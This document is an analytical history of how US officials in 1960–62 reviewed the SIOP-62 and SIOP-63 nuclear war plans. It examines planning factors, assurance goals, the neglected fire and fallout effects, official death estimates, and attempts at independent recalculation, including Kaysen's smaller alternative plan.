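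In January 1962 the Pacific commander objected to how Power meant to use the factor. He wanted the planners to apply it only when estimating the damage from the finished plan. A pessimistic factor used at that stage lowers the predicted damage without changing the plan, whereas using it earlier, when assigning weapons, leads planners to assign more weapons to each target. Power kept it in the assignment stage, noting that the Joint Chiefs had heard the objection and had not told him to change anything.

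Power was less consistent about factors that nobody could measure. He dropped the clobber factor because it was too hard to determine accurately. He kept the weather factor, though he admitted that nobody could prove it right or wrong either. He accused the Atlantic command of trying to improve the "bookkeeping" by removing it. The Joint Chiefs' new guidance did require a weather factor, but Power chose to calculate it the old way. Leaving out a factor is also an estimate, because it assumes that the loss is zero.

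Each of these disputes was fairly small, but their combined effect could change how many aircraft a target got. Suppose a bomber flies 1,000 nautical miles through unknown defenses, 500 of them at low level, and has a 0.80 chance of arriving before the planners allow for either hazard. Its chance falls to 0.68 under SIOP-62's factors, but only to 0.76 under SIOP-63's. If the minimum is 0.75, the planners need two bombers under the old factors and one under the new ones. Changing only one of the two factors would still have left them needing two.

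Every command also had a stake in the estimates. The weather factor reduced the value of the Navy's carrier aircraft, and the Atlantic and Pacific commands opposed it. Burke expected Power to start questioning the reliability of weapons outside SAC, and told his officers to prepare. A pessimistic estimate of another command's weapons helps a command argue for more of its own. An overseer should therefore check whose weapons an estimate affects as well as whether it is high or low.

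### Why SIOP-62 averaged 85 percent

Some of the gap between the 75 percent minimum for assurance of delivery and the 85 percent average was unavoidable, because planners can only assign whole weapons. In the example, one missile falls short of 75 percent, and adding a second raises the assurance to 92.5 percent. Any plan that gets every target over a minimum will have an average above it.

Higher goals for the more important targets explain only part of the excess. Even with Blackburn's 200 or so aim points at 97 percent, the others must have averaged about 82 percent.

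Spare forces probably raised the average further, because the ground rules Blouin and Ingelido circulated assigned follow-on forces to targets the alert force would already have struck. Burke conceded that the rules allowed using every committed weapon, but he questioned whether the attack needed them all and whether it would be wiser to hold some back. The planners had resolved to use only the weapons required, but with no maximum for assurance, they could always count a second or third weapon on the same target as required.

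The planners added still more weapons because they lacked data on missiles. Burke noted that the reliability factors for missiles led them to put a large number of missiles on targets and then back up each one with a bomb from an aircraft. He thought this was probably reasonable while so little was known about missiles, as long as the planners corrected it when they learned more.

The 85 percent average was not extravagant, and it was much easier to defend than the 97 percent goals. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Study 2009 had considered forces that could provide between 75 and 90 percent assurance and had judged that anything in that range should deter the Soviet Union.

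Burke explained the problem with such goals in his December 1960 memo, writing that at high levels of assurance "the flat part of the curve is reached". With p = 0.654, the second missile adds 23 percentage points to the chance of success, the third adds 8, the fourth adds 3 and the fifth adds 1. A weapon on the flat part uses as much of the stockpile as the first but adds almost nothing to the chance of success.

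High goals and cautious estimates also compound each other. A goal of 97 percent takes four missiles per target with the original estimates and seven with the cautious ones. An overseer who agreed to raise the goal from 90 to 97 percent, and separately agreed to the four lower estimates, would have raised the number of missiles per target from three to seven. According to Burke, everyone but the Air Force thought the assurance criteria were probably too high, or at least wrong for some types of target, though he did not consider this a fatal defect in a first plan. Planners continued to set high goals. A Joint Staff review of June 1964, obtained by the National Security Archive (2018), set a damage requirement of 95 percent for the top-priority nuclear targets.

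### When weapons fail together

Weapons might fail together for reasons other than sharing a base. The formula assumes that failures are independent, which is reasonable for a loose wire in a single missile, but wrong for a design flaw in every missile of the same type, or for a Soviet radar that works better than expected.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a hidden flaw will stop every missile of one type, and each missile's overall chance of success is still 0.654. The formula gives 96 percent for three missiles, but the true figure is 88 percent, and adding more missiles of that type can never raise it above 90. Replacing one of the three with an equally good weapon of a different type that does not share the flaw raises the chance to 94 percent. The sensible response to a shared flaw is therefore to use different types of weapons, because adding more of the same type makes the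 plan bigger without fixing the problem.

This is a good argument for some of what the planners did in 1960. Backing up a missile with an aircraft protects against a flaw in the missile, even though it looks wasteful if both are reliable, so a reviewer should not automatically treat it as padding.

The weather factor had the opposite fault. It applied to aircraft that could not attack reliably in bad weather or darkness, which made up 22 percent of SIOP-62's force. The planners averaged the chance of delivery in good conditions with the chance in prohibitive ones. If those chances are 80 and 10 percent, the average is 45 percent, and the formula gives two such aircraft a 70 percent chance that at least one will succeed. But two aircraft that arrive together meet the same weather. Their chance is 96 percent in good conditions and 19 percent in prohibitive ones, which averages 57.5 percent.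 Power defended the factor as pessimistic, and it may have been for a single aircraft, but the method could make the plan look better than it was when aircraft attacked in pairs.

The Institute for Defense Analyses later studied these shared failures in *Strategic Offensive Weapons Employment in the Time Period About 1975* (1969), which the Pentagon's Weapons Systems Evaluation Group issued as its Report 148. The report compared two ways of assigning a mixed force of weapons to targets. The first was meant to do the most total damage, assuming that everything worked. It assigned only one type of weapon to most targets, so if one type failed, a large part of the target list could escape damage. The second assigned each type as if it were the only type in the force. This did less damage when everything worked but much more when one or more types failed.

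A planner could compromise by assuming a probability of such a failure anywhere from zero to nearly one. The study acknowledged that there was no factual basis for this probability, so the choice depended on how optimistic or conservative the planner wanted to be. One of its cautious options gave each of two separate forces enough weapons to meet the whole objective, then added a smaller third force. That more than doubles the requirement because of a probability nobody can measure, so the people responsible for the plan ought to choose it themselves.

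### When pessimism is wise

Power's general defense was that it is better to "err on the side of being pessimistic" about one's own forces and plan accordingly. His argument had some merit, because nobody had fought a nuclear war against a defended country, test data on missiles were scarce, and a commander could not count on sending more weapons after the first attack failed. If a Soviet bomber base survived, its aircraft might destroy American cities, and one unnecessary weapon could seem a minor waste by comparison.

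This argument is much stronger for a bomber base than for a steel works, because a surviving steel works cannot destroy an American city the same day. The margin for each target should therefore depend on what happens if the attack on it fails. Power stated his principle about American capability in general, without distinguishing between targets.

It also leaves out the harm done by being wrong in the other direction. Under the original estimates, an average of 3.6 of the five missiles in the example would arrive at a target that needed only one success. An official who read that the plan had a 94 percent chance of success would not have known this. An estimate that understates how well the weapons will work also understates how much destruction they will cause, including how many people they will kill.

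Most importantly, it is reasonable to add a margin for a given risk only once. In SIOP-62 the planners could allow for the risk that a weapon would not arrive by assuming heavy losses to defenses, setting an assurance goal well above the minimum, and adding a backup aircraft. Each allowance made sense on its own. Blackburn complained that very high damage criteria compounded the high assurance levels. He estimated that, under the planners' approach, it would take 300 to 500 kilotons to do the damage that 20 kilotons had done at Hiroshima. He was arguing the Navy's case and did not show his calculation, but this was the right kind of comparison.

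An overseer can look for double counting without being able to do the plan's calculations. The planners should list every allowance and the risk it covers. If two allowances cover the same risk, they should drop one or explain why they need both. It is usually better to use the best estimate for each factor and add one visible margin at the end, where somebody with authority can argue about its size.

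In the Institute for Defense Analyses' study, analysts planned attacks using optimistic, middle and pessimistic factors, then calculated how each plan would perform if the weapons turned out to be good, middling or poor. The damage depended very directly on the weapons' true chance of arriving, and much less on errors in the factors used for planning.

The analysts got this result by testing how to distribute a fixed number of weapons, which can hide the effect of a changed input, as in the earlier two-target example. The result therefore doesn't show that the disputes of 1961 were pointless. The factors matter far more when someone uses them to decide how many weapons the country needs. The same study found that demanding the highest level of damage under the worst assumptions would take the entire American force, and that many of those weapons would be wasted if conditions turned out better.

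Its alternative was to set different goals for different conditions: a high level of damage if things go well and an acceptable minimum if they go badly. In the example, a planner who insists on 90 percent under the cautious estimates needs five missiles, while one who accepts 80 percent needs only three. Those three give 82 percent if the cautious estimates are right and 96 percent if the original ones are. The overseer then has to say how bad a result is tolerable in bad conditions, which is a policy question that officials can answer.

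In 1991, thirty years after SIOP-62, GAO reported that the planners and their supporting staff still tended to estimate damage conservatively because they wanted to be sure of achieving their objectives. GAO relied on briefings, manuals and interviews. It could not see the policy documents or the details of the plan, so it could not say how large the margins were.

GAO found that estimates of the hardness of some Soviet targets had changed several times, but only one change resulted from something the Soviets had done. The Defense Intelligence Agency made the others after weapons-effects tests, computer modeling or new intelligence. It is reasonable to revise an estimate when better evidence arrives. But a higher estimate of hardness lowers the expected damage, and GAO noted that military judgment could turn this into a need for more or better weapons. The United States could therefore appear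 to need a larger force even though the targets themselves had not changed.

Testing can settle some of these estimates. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* describes a U.S. Strategic Command instruction that prescribes how the services derive reliability and accuracy from operational tests. The instruction also has a separate measure for the chance that crews will receive a valid order and carry it out correctly. This makes crew failures easier to find than they were inside Power's 5 percent for bombs. No test can show how a whole force would perform against a real enemy, so some estimates will always rest on judgment.

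An overseer can check the record of how planners responded when their estimates changed. If planners add weapons whenever an estimate gets worse, they should remove some when it gets better. If the number of weapons on a target has only ever gone up, the planners should have to explain why.

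## Ask what the calculation leaves out

A sensitivity test can only change numbers that are already in the calculation. A reviewer could have tested SIOP-62 with the highest and lowest estimates of reliability, accuracy and bomber losses without learning that the bombs would set cities on fire, because the planners calculated damage from blast alone. To find a gap like this, a reviewer has to compare the calculation with something outside it, such as a real bombing, a question the planners never asked, or a list of everything a nuclear weapon does.

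### Compare the plan with something that has happened

SIOP-62's damage criteria called for three 80-kiloton weapons to destroy a city like Nagasaki. The National Security Archive points out that the United States had devastated the real Nagasaki with one 22-kiloton bomb, which had about one-eleventh of their combined explosive power.

That ratio is a little unfair, because the planners expected some weapons not to arrive. A better comparison is between the 1945 bomb and a single 80-kiloton weapon. The area destroyed by blast grows roughly as the two-thirds power of the yield, so one such weapon would wreck about 2.4 times as much area as the 1945 bomb. The need for backups could explain why there were three weapons, but not why each was so much larger than the bomb that had been enough in 1945.

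Burke thought the damage criteria were to blame. Burr (2004), in *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms*, quotes his complaint that the damage at Hiroshima would not have met them, even at facilities that could not operate at all and were never repaired. A factory that has permanently stopped working is no use to an enemy even if its walls are standing, so if Burke was right, the planners were using weapons to wreck buildings that would already have been useless.

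The bombings of two Japanese cities are weak evidence about runways or concrete bunkers, and a mismatch does not show which assumption caused it. A reviewer can narrow down the cause by asking the planners to apply their method to the Nagasaki bomb, using its actual yield, height and point of explosion. If they predict that the city's factories would have kept working, their method of calculating damage is wrong. If they predict roughly what happened, the extra weapons must have another cause, such as the damage criteria or the safety margins in the planning factors.

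### Ask for a number the planners do not report

In the spring of 1961 Daniel Ellsberg was advising the Defense Department on loan from RAND, a research organization funded mainly by the Air Force. He drafted a question asking the Joint Chiefs how many people would die in the Soviet Union and China if they carried out their plans for general war. Robert Komer, a White House aide, sent it in President Kennedy's name.

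Ellsberg (2009) writes in *American Planning for a Hundred Holocausts* that Air Force planners he worked with were convinced nobody had ever calculated how many people the plan would kill. He told Democracy Now! that they had exact figures for targets and aircraft but "not victims." He asked about only two countries so that the Joint Staff could not ask for more time to work out the deaths in Albania. He expected the Chiefs either to admit that they had no estimate or to improvise one that was absurdly low. Either response would have helped the new Secretary of Defense, Robert McNamara, press for changes to the plan.

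The Chiefs answered within about a week and showed no embarrassment. Their graph started at 275 million immediate deaths and rose to 325 million after six months, as injuries and fallout killed more people. Ellsberg then asked about the rest of the world. The Chiefs added roughly 100 million deaths in Eastern Europe, perhaps 100 million in Western Europe, depending on the wind, and at least 100 million in mostly neutral countries near the Soviet bloc and China, such as Finland, Austria, India and Japan. Ellsberg puts the total at about 600 million. That figure excludes the injured and anyone killed by Soviet retaliation.

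Other official estimates from the period are lower. Unredacted describes a June 1961 Joint Chiefs report on the Berlin crisis that calculated deaths specifically for SIOP-62. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a secret group that studied hypothetical nuclear wars for the President, also made estimates. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014) summarizes its reports.

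| Estimate | Attack | Countries covered | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subcommittee, 1958 | Retaliation in an imagined war in 1961 | Whole Sino-Soviet bloc | 71 million at once, 196 million after 30 days |
| Joint Chiefs' first answer, 1961 | General war plan, striking first | Soviet Union and China | 275 million at once, 325 million after six months |
| Joint Chiefs' second answer, 1961 | The same | Those two, the rest of Europe and neutral neighbors | About 600 million |
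| Berlin report, June 1961 | SIOP-62, full force | Soviet Union and China | 108 million and 104 million |
| Berlin report, June 1961 | SIOP-62, alert force only | Soviet Union | About 80 million |
| Subcommittee, July 1961 | Retaliation after a surprise attack in 1963 | Soviet Union and China | 67 million and 76 million after a month |

Burr (2023) contrasts the Berlin report's total of 212 million deaths in the Soviet Union and China with Ellsberg's 600 million, which covers much of the Northern Hemisphere. Ellsberg's comparable figure, for the Soviet Union and China alone, is 275 to 325 million. Deaths in later months may explain part of the remaining gap, but historians can't check because nobody has found the documents Ellsberg saw.

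His figure for Eastern Europe is the hardest to accept. For it to be right, nearly all of the roughly 100 million people in the Soviet Union's allies there would have had to die. The Berlin report's estimate for Poland, the most populous of these countries, was about 2.6 million casualties. Either the two estimates used very different assumptions about fallout or Ellsberg, writing 48 years later, misremembered. In a smaller discrepancy, the Berlin report puts Soviet deaths under the full attack at 54 percent of the population, although 108 million out of 217 million is 50 percent.

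Eisenhower had received the subcommittee's estimates of deaths, so the colonels were not quite right that nobody had counted the dead. But those estimates were for imagined wars, and he approved the policy behind SIOP-62 before anyone had written the plan. An overseer should ask how many people the actual plan would kill, and should specify the attack, the countries, the period and the causes of death to include. Without those specifications, two honest staffs can produce totals that differ by hundreds of millions.

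The overseer should also make clear that the death toll counts against a plan. According to the National Security Archive, the Joint Staff's 1964 review raised the possibility of using "population loss as the primary yardstick" for how well an attack destroyed enemy society. By that measure, more deaths would have counted as a better result.

### Look for effects that the planners count as zero

The Chiefs' death estimates left out fire, according to Ellsberg. The planners' damage calculations also left it out. Lynn Eden, a scholar at Stanford University, set out to explain why in her book *Whole World on Fire* (2004).

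In Eden's account, as Burr summarizes it, the omission grew out of the bombing campaigns of the Second World War. Air Force analysts studied Hiroshima and Nagasaki mainly to learn about blast, and by the early 1950s they had a system of "vulnerability numbers" that predicted blast damage to different structures quite well. For a 1953 nuclear test in Nevada, the testers made a house highly resistant to fire so they could measure the damage from blast alone. Each study improved the predictions for blast but not for fire, so fire seemed increasingly unpredictable. Eden calls this an "organizational frame", meaning an organization's settled way of defining and solving problems.

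Zimmerman (2005), in a hostile review that shares the title of Eden's book, *Whole World on Fire*, accused her of alleging a conspiracy. Eden replied in Physics Today (2005) that she had argued vigorously against the idea that the Air Force ignored fire to justify more bombs. Harold Brode, a physicist whose research she used, wrote in the same issue that experts on the strength of structures had helped develop the targeting method, but no comparable experts on fire had. If Eden and Brode are right, a planner can leave gaps like this in good faith, and an overseer who looks only for bad motives will miss them.

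Leaving out fire mattered more as weapons grew, because the radius of blast damage increases roughly as the cube root of the yield, while the distance at which heat starts fires in clear air increases roughly as the square root. Going from 20 kilotons to one megaton therefore multiplies the blast radius by about 3.7 and the fire radius by about 7. A 1990 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency estimated that fire would destroy everything out to two to five times the radius of blast damage, or four to 25 times the area.

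Before SIOP-62 took effect, senior officials noticed that its damage calculations counted only blast. In November 1960 Gates had an aide warn Power that this had perhaps "increased unrealistically" the number of weapons required. Burke was certain that there would be many firestorms. Kistiakowsky told Eisenhower that the planners had neglected heat, fire and fallout. According to Strategic Air Command, the Army, the Navy and the Atlantic and Pacific commands all wanted the damage criteria to include fire and radiation, so that the planners could send fewer weapons.

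The planners replied in a June 1961 study that the spread of fire depended on too many things, that Nagasaki had not had a firestorm, and that firestorms "may or may not occur." They had a point that fires were hard to predict. Zimmerman notes that reliable methods of calculating mass fires did not appear until the 1980s. As late as 1979, *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, found "no basis for estimating" the probability that separate fires would merge into one.

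Eden disputes the claim about Nagasaki, citing the physicist Theodore Postol. The city lies in a sloping valley, which acted like a fireplace and drew the fire uphill. She also relies on Brode's work from the early 1980s. Brode and Richard Small argued that a nuclear explosion starts so many fires at once that a large area fire is bound to follow. They thought fire damage could be predicted as reliably as blast damage, despite uncertainties such as weather.

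The planners were wrong to count fire damage as zero, even if they were right that fire was unpredictable. The missile in the earlier examples had a 0.727 chance of arriving and, if it arrived, a 0.90 chance of doing the required damage by blast. The planner needed three missiles to reach a 90 percent chance of that damage. Suppose that when blast fails, there is an even chance that fire destroys the target anyway. The probability of damage from a missile that arrives rises from 0.90 to 0.95, and two missiles give a 90.4 percent chance. Treating "may or may not occur" as a coin toss therefore saves one missile in three. Two missiles still give 90.3 percent if fire depends on weather that is the same for both.

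Leaving out fire damage matters mainly for targets that burn, such as factories and cities, and much less for runways or buried command posts. SIOP-62 used every committed weapon anyway, so the omission affected the plan itself less than it affected claims about how many weapons the country needed. Eden argues in *City on Fire* (2004) that it let planners demand a far larger arsenal than necessary. The direction of the error is clear, but its size is much less certain because nobody outside the government can rerun the plans with fire included.

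Leaving out fire gave a low estimate of what the weapons would do and, like other low estimates, also understated how many people they would kill. The planners could have used blast alone for a low estimate of damage and blast plus fire for a high estimate of deaths. Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the staff's deputy director, canceled further research on fire in the early 1990s. "Fire is gravy," he told Eden, and he saw no particular need to measure it.

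Ellsberg is too confident that counting fire would have doubled the 600 million deaths. Much of his total came from fallout in countries the United States would not have bombed. In the bombed cities, many of the people fire would have killed were already counted. A 1961 estimate cited by the National Security Archive put casualties in Soviet cities at 71 percent, a figure that could not have doubled.

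Reviewers cannot catch every omission. In an extract that WTTW published from his 2017 book, Ellsberg argues that smoke from the burning cities would have blocked sunlight, ruined harvests and starved nearly everyone on Earth. Scientists did not work out that danger until the 1980s, so no official could have asked about it in 1961. Officials could have asked about the fires themselves, because RAND's analysts had predicted in 1952 that a five-megaton bomb would cause a firestorm out to four miles. The Net Evaluation Subcommittee's 1958 report also estimated that fires from a Soviet attack would burn 169,000 square miles of the United States.

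### Check the fallout limits against the whole attack

The planners did count fallout in one respect. The Joint Chiefs had set limits on the radiation that the attack could cause in friendly and neutral countries and in the Soviet Union's allies. The planners called these limits "constraints" and calculated doses at monitor points.

The SIOP-62 planners calculated fallout as if only one weapon, the largest assigned, would explode at each aim point. But they had assigned extra weapons in case some failed, and the full force would have sent an average of about three to each aim point. If each weapon had a 0.727 chance of arriving, about 2.2 of every three would arrive, so the calculation left out the fallout from the additional weapons that exploded.

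Strategic Air Command's history of SIOP-63 says the earlier plan stayed within the radiation limits because planners had set many weapons to explode in the air, which produces less fallout than exploding them on the ground. But Burr, drawing on the command's history of SIOP-62, reports that radiation would have exceeded the limits. Both could be true if one statement assumes a single weapon per aim point and the other counts more, but the released documents don't show whether this explains the difference.

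The guidance for SIOP-63 told the planners to add up the fallout from successive weapons. When they did, the doses at some monitor points exceeded the limits. They tried using smaller weapons, detonating them higher, and switching aircraft and missiles, but in May 1962 the doses were still too high. They lowered the yields and raised the detonations as far as they could, then considered removing some attacks. When the Joint Chiefs approved the plan in June, it still exceeded the limits under some conditions. The Chiefs told Power to keep trying and had the Joint Staff reexamine the limits themselves.

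The planners apparently could not meet both the damage goals and the fallout limits. Burr suggests that the damage goals may have taken priority, though the details remain secret. Somebody with authority over both should have made that choice openly. The attempts to reduce fallout also show why a reviewer needs to know about every effect. Exploding a weapon higher to reduce fallout generally spreads its heat over a wider area, so it could start more fires, which the planners were not counting.

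The planners also ignored fallout from Soviet weapons. Someone living near a monitor point would receive a dose from both sides' weapons, and nearby Soviet explosions could use up much of the limit before any American fallout arrived. The command's history says only that the calculation covered SIOP weapons, and gives no reason. The planners may have applied the limits only to their own plan because they could not control Soviet weapons. That makes sense for judging their compliance, but if the limits were meant to protect people, the planners should have reported the total dose as well.

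### Ask which facts about the war the plan ignores

A plan can also leave out a fact about the situation in which someone will use it. The Marine Corps commandant objected that the single target list did not account for which communist countries were actually at war with the United States.

According to Burr, the plan had 16 options based on how much warning the United States received. They ranged from launching the alert force immediately to launching the full force after 28 hours of preparation. Warning time affected how many weapons the United States could launch. Apart from the President's power to withhold strikes on some countries, the plan had no comparable set of options based on who had started the war.

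By the Berlin report's estimates, if the Soviet Union had attacked alone and the United States had carried out the full plan, about 104 million of the dead would have been Chinese.

Changing one document did not remove the assumption that the Soviet Union and China were a single enemy from others. By 1964 the guidance for the SIOP recognized the split between the two countries and allowed the United States to spare either. But that March President Johnson approved separate emergency instructions for commanders who had lost contact with Washington after an attack. The National Security Archive reports that these still provided for retaliation against the whole "Sino-Soviet" bloc, including countries that had not attacked. Johnson did not drop that requirement until 1968.

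## Have the plan recalculated independently

By the summer of 1961, critics had questioned SIOP-62's damage criteria, its assurance goals, its fallout calculation and its neglect of fire. Few of these objections changed anything that year, partly because only the planners could work out how much each one mattered. An independent recalculation, in which outsiders rework the plan or its results using models the planner doesn't control, would have let others work this out too. The Navy attempted one in 1961, and Power's response made the next attempt harder.

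### The approval in Omaha

Gates, the Joint Chiefs and the commanders who would carry out the plan met in Omaha on 1–2 December 1960. Burke described Power's presentation as comprehensive and "very smooth". He also reported "great pressure" to approve the plan but did not say who applied it. The attendees approved the plan before the target list was ready and "without study of SIOP by conferees", as Burke told his admirals afterwards.

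Burke had expected this. In August he asked Gates to give the Chiefs all the planners' data, partly to prevent a "snow job", according to his own memorandum of the conversation, which the State Department later published. In a transcript from the National Security Archive, he complained to Navy Secretary Franke that the Chiefs and the Secretary of Defense had not made SAC "amenable to control". Gates agreed to share the data, but four months of hurried planning and a two-day meeting left the Chiefs almost no time to use it.

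The briefings were long and complex, and Gates and the naval officers asked nearly all the questions. The Navy had about 40 people on the planning staff, which probably helped its admirals know what to ask.

There was a reasonable case for approving the plan. The commanders all agreed that it was better than the earlier ones, and Burke accepted it on the understanding that the directives and procedures would change before the next one. But that was a low standard, because the earlier plans might have sent bombers through each other's explosions. A plan could be better than those and still use twice as many weapons as its purpose required.

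Those at the meeting generally agreed that a better test would be for a group in Washington, directly under the Chiefs, to war game the plan. Burke thought this would come closest to an unbiased evaluation, whereas a game run by the planners would smack "of their inspecting themselves". The Chiefs could have approved the plan for only a few months and made any extension depend on the game. By approving it outright, they gave up their best way to make sure the game took place.

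### Power's reply to Kistiakowsky

The Joint Chiefs received an extract from Kistiakowsky's critical report in January 1961. Power commented on the report at length and, according to Strategic Air Command, felt its conclusions reflected "a lack of complete familiarization with procedures employed by JSTPS."

Power may have been right about that, since Kistiakowsky had spent only three days at the briefings. But Kistiakowsky could have misunderstood some procedures and still been correct about the plan. Power didn't identify any error in his reply, so Kistiakowsky had nothing specific to answer. To prove that he understood the procedures well enough, he would have needed files, programs and staff that Power controlled. Power could also decide how much familiarity was "complete", so he could have given the same reply after Kistiakowsky had spent another week in Omaha.

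An overseer who hears this reply should ask which procedure the critic misunderstood and how the conclusion would change. Kistiakowsky, for instance, reported that people had redone the computer's work in two parts of the plan. If he was wrong, the staff could have shown this by putting the computer's output next to the final version. SAC's historians quoted only one phrase from Power's comments, so he may have offered such answers.

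The Chiefs could also turn to the Atlantic command's representative on the planning staff, who knew its procedures and essentially agreed with Kistiakowsky. Power could hardly claim that a member of his own staff didn't understand its work.

In April 1961 the Chiefs told the planners to study their own methods. Power sent them the study in June and assured them that his staff had completed "improvements and refinements". In comments attached to the study, the Atlantic and Pacific representatives denied this. The Pacific representative thought the procedures had changed only in minor ways, and called for "a searching analysis of methodology and philosophy" before the next plan. The Chiefs had no separate calculation they could use to determine who was right.

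### The Navy's simulation of SIOP-62

On 5 December 1960, three days after the Omaha meeting, Power ordered a war game of his own. He put Major General C. M. Eisenhart, the head of the division that matched weapons to targets, in charge of it. Teams of officers would play the two sides by hand in one part of the game, and a computer model would simulate the attack with an element of chance in the other. Power settled the policy committee's disputes about the assumptions, including one in April 1961 about what the Soviet team could assume in its attacks on Polaris submarines.

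Such assumptions can largely determine a game's result. In a 1986 WGBH interview, *Rivalry Between Military Branches over Nuclear Targeting*, Gerald Miller, the Navy's representative on the first planning staff, described a game from that spring, probably the same one. Three Polaris submarines faced an enemy that SAC's intelligence staff had drawn up. The Soviet side had nine groups of warships, attack submarines faster than the American ones, aircraft with ten-kiloton depth charges, and about 1,000 fishing trawlers, many of them able to hunt submarines. Miller found it "unbelievable what we allowed them to put into this war game". He was a Navy man recalling an old rivalry after 25 years, and some details may be exaggerated. But if the game was anything like his description, its result depended mostly on SAC's view of the Soviet navy.

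In early August 1961 the planners received the results of a simulation that the Navy had run without them. SAC's history does not name the civilian organizations that took part or give the Navy's conclusions. Power considered the conclusions invalid because he thought the assumptions were unrealistic.

Power's first complaint, on 7 August, was about security. He told the Chiefs that the civilians did not normally have access to information about the strengths and weaknesses of American forces, their tactics, or their penetration aids (devices that help bombers and missiles get past defenses). He feared that the Navy had compromised the war plan. The Navy answered two days later that it was confident the plan had not been compromised.

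Power nevertheless stopped all of his staff's manual games and had the material from them destroyed. On 12 August he asked the Chiefs to have the other commands stop any games involving SAC's forces. He sent the Chiefs his conclusions about the Navy's study on 7 September, a month after he raised the alarm.

The Navy could have tested the complaint about unrealistic assumptions by running its model again with Power's assumptions, though SAC's history mentions no such run. If the results had stayed much the same, the dispute about realism would not have mattered. If they had changed, the Chiefs would have known which assumptions to investigate.

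Power had good security reasons to ask who these civilians were and why they needed the information. The Soviet Union would have learned comparatively little from a stolen target list, because it already knew where its own bases were. But it could have learned from a stolen war game which routes the bombers would fly and which defenses would stop them. Each organization that takes part adds people who might leak, and nobody can make a tactic secret again once the enemy knows it.

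His remedy is much harder to defend. Destroying his own staff's papers could not erase what the Navy's civilians remembered or had on file, and it hurt the Chiefs. In November 1961 their new war games group asked for the SIOP-62 material to help it study what the United States and the Soviet bloc could still do after an attack. The planners replied that they had destroyed everything about the two sides' plans.

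The Chiefs gave Power only part of what he wanted. On 30 August they barred civilian contractors from war games of current plans, but they let commanders keep evaluating the parts of a plan that directly concerned them. Detailed rules in November assigned games of the main war plans to the operational commanders and to Power as director of the planning staff, but not to Navy headquarters, which had run the simulation. A commander who could test only part of the plan also had no good way to find out whether the whole plan was too large.

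In April 1962 the Chiefs told Power to war game SIOP-63, even though they now had their own war games group. The planners were again checking their own work, as Burke had feared. A few analysts with security clearances could have worked for the Chiefs, using the planners' data but their own model, which would have addressed most of Power's concern about leaks. The Pentagon already had such people in its Weapons Systems Evaluation Group.

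### Who settled disputes on the planning staff

Officers on the planning staff could see how it worked without anyone's permission, so having their own officers there was the other services' best remaining way to challenge the plan. Burke had understood this from the start. Miller recalled that Power expected five or six naval officers in 1960. The first plane brought about 25, and more followed. Miller could choose anyone in the Navy, and he took two officers who had been at the Naval War College for only two weeks.

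An officer with a seat did not necessarily act for Burke. Miller's orders told him to report to Power, and Burke twice summoned him to Washington to tell him he was not doing his job. Miller also came to respect SAC's targeting methods, which he thought far more professional than those of the other services. This is a normal problem with inside representatives, who learn enough to criticize the planner well but also work for the planner and may come to agree with it.

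Once SIOP-62 was finished, Power cut the staff from 302 to 186. The Air Force held 129 of the remaining posts, or 69 percent, down from 73 percent in Blackburn's 1960 count. Sixteen of the 34 key posts, all in the division that prepared the target list, were open to the best-qualified officer from any service. This was some improvement on the first plan, when, according to Burke, Air Force officers held every key post except the deputy director's. Nearly all of those officers also held jobs at SAC, so any of them who challenged SAC's estimates were challenging their own command.

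The deputy director, an admiral, saw little chance of enlarging the staff. To get more people to check the plan, the other services would first have to show a deficiency in it, and the staff had just completed the plan successfully.

A majority of the policy committee could not bind Power, but members from outside SAC still won several of the arguments about planning factors. They also won a dispute over which forces counted as being on alert. SAC, the Alaskan command and the Air Force wanted to count only forces "constantly prepared to launch". The Army, the Navy, the Marines and the Atlantic, Pacific and European commands wanted each commander to judge which of their forces could launch on warning of an attack. Power doubted that the staff needed a definition, but he chose the one that left the judgment to each commander.

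The same members got much less when they questioned the method. The Atlantic representative asked for a smaller target list, fewer weapons on it and a reserve force. The Pacific commander objected to assigning SAC's and Polaris's weapons before those of the regional commands. Power refused to change this sequence, arguing that the Chiefs might divert the regional forces to another emergency.

The difference probably comes from the evidence each challenge required. A member who thought a dud rate was too high could bring test results to the meeting. But showing that the method produced too large a plan required a second plan, made from the same guidance by a different method, and nobody on the staff had one.

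The planners briefed the Chiefs on the Pacific commander's objections in January 1962, and on 9 June the Chiefs received a summary of the disagreements within the staff. They approved SIOP-63 ten days later, when it was too late to act on the larger objections.

### Kaysen's rival plan

Carl Kaysen, a Harvard economist on the White House staff, came closer to producing a second plan. In the summer of 1961 the Soviet Union was threatening Western access to West Berlin. If fighting there went badly, American plans led to SIOP-62, the full nuclear attack. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, Kaysen (1961) asked General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military representative, whether the President would really be ready, after the defeat of three divisions, to order an attack that would kill about half of the Soviet population.

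Kaysen's memo included a summary of SIOP-62 with enough figures for a rough recalculation. The plan assigned 3,423 weapons to 1,077 aim points, or about 3.2 each, and the average weapon had a 56.8 percent chance of delivery. If the planners had spread the weapons evenly, the chance that at least one would reach its aim point would have been about 93 percent:

1 − (1 − 0.568)^3.2 ≈ 0.93

The official average, 87 percent, should be the lower figure because the planners put extra weapons on some aim points, where those weapons added little. The figures are therefore consistent.

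A recalculation that uses the planner's own inputs can't show whether those inputs are right. If the true chance of delivery were 40 percent, the same formula would give 80 percent, and if it were 75 percent, nearly 99. Kaysen complained that the averages could be much too high or much too low, and that the official results should have given a range of outcomes instead of a single set. He also found that one official paper gave two totals for bombers and missiles, 2,258 and 2,338, without explaining the difference.

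His main proposal was a much smaller surprise attack on the Soviet forces that could strike the United States. He counted 46 bomber bases, 26 staging bases and 16 aim points at missile sites. The staging bases, where bombers would stop on their way to the United States, could wait for a later wave. Censors removed one of his assumptions from the released memo, but it survives in Major William Smith's summary for Taylor (National Security Archive, *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, 1961).

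| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Count the aim points | 88 |
| Leave the 26 staging bases for later | 62 |
| Have 21 of the bombers attack two nearby targets each | 41 bombers |
| Allow for losing a quarter of the bombers on the way | 55 bombers |

Kaysen estimated that this first raid would kill fewer than a million people in the Soviet Union, and probably not many more than 500,000.

A rival plan is harder to dismiss than a criticism. Power could tell Kistiakowsky that he did not understand the planners' procedures, but that objection would not work against Kaysen, who was not using them. To reject Kaysen's plan on its merits, the planners would have had to say which of his assumptions was wrong.

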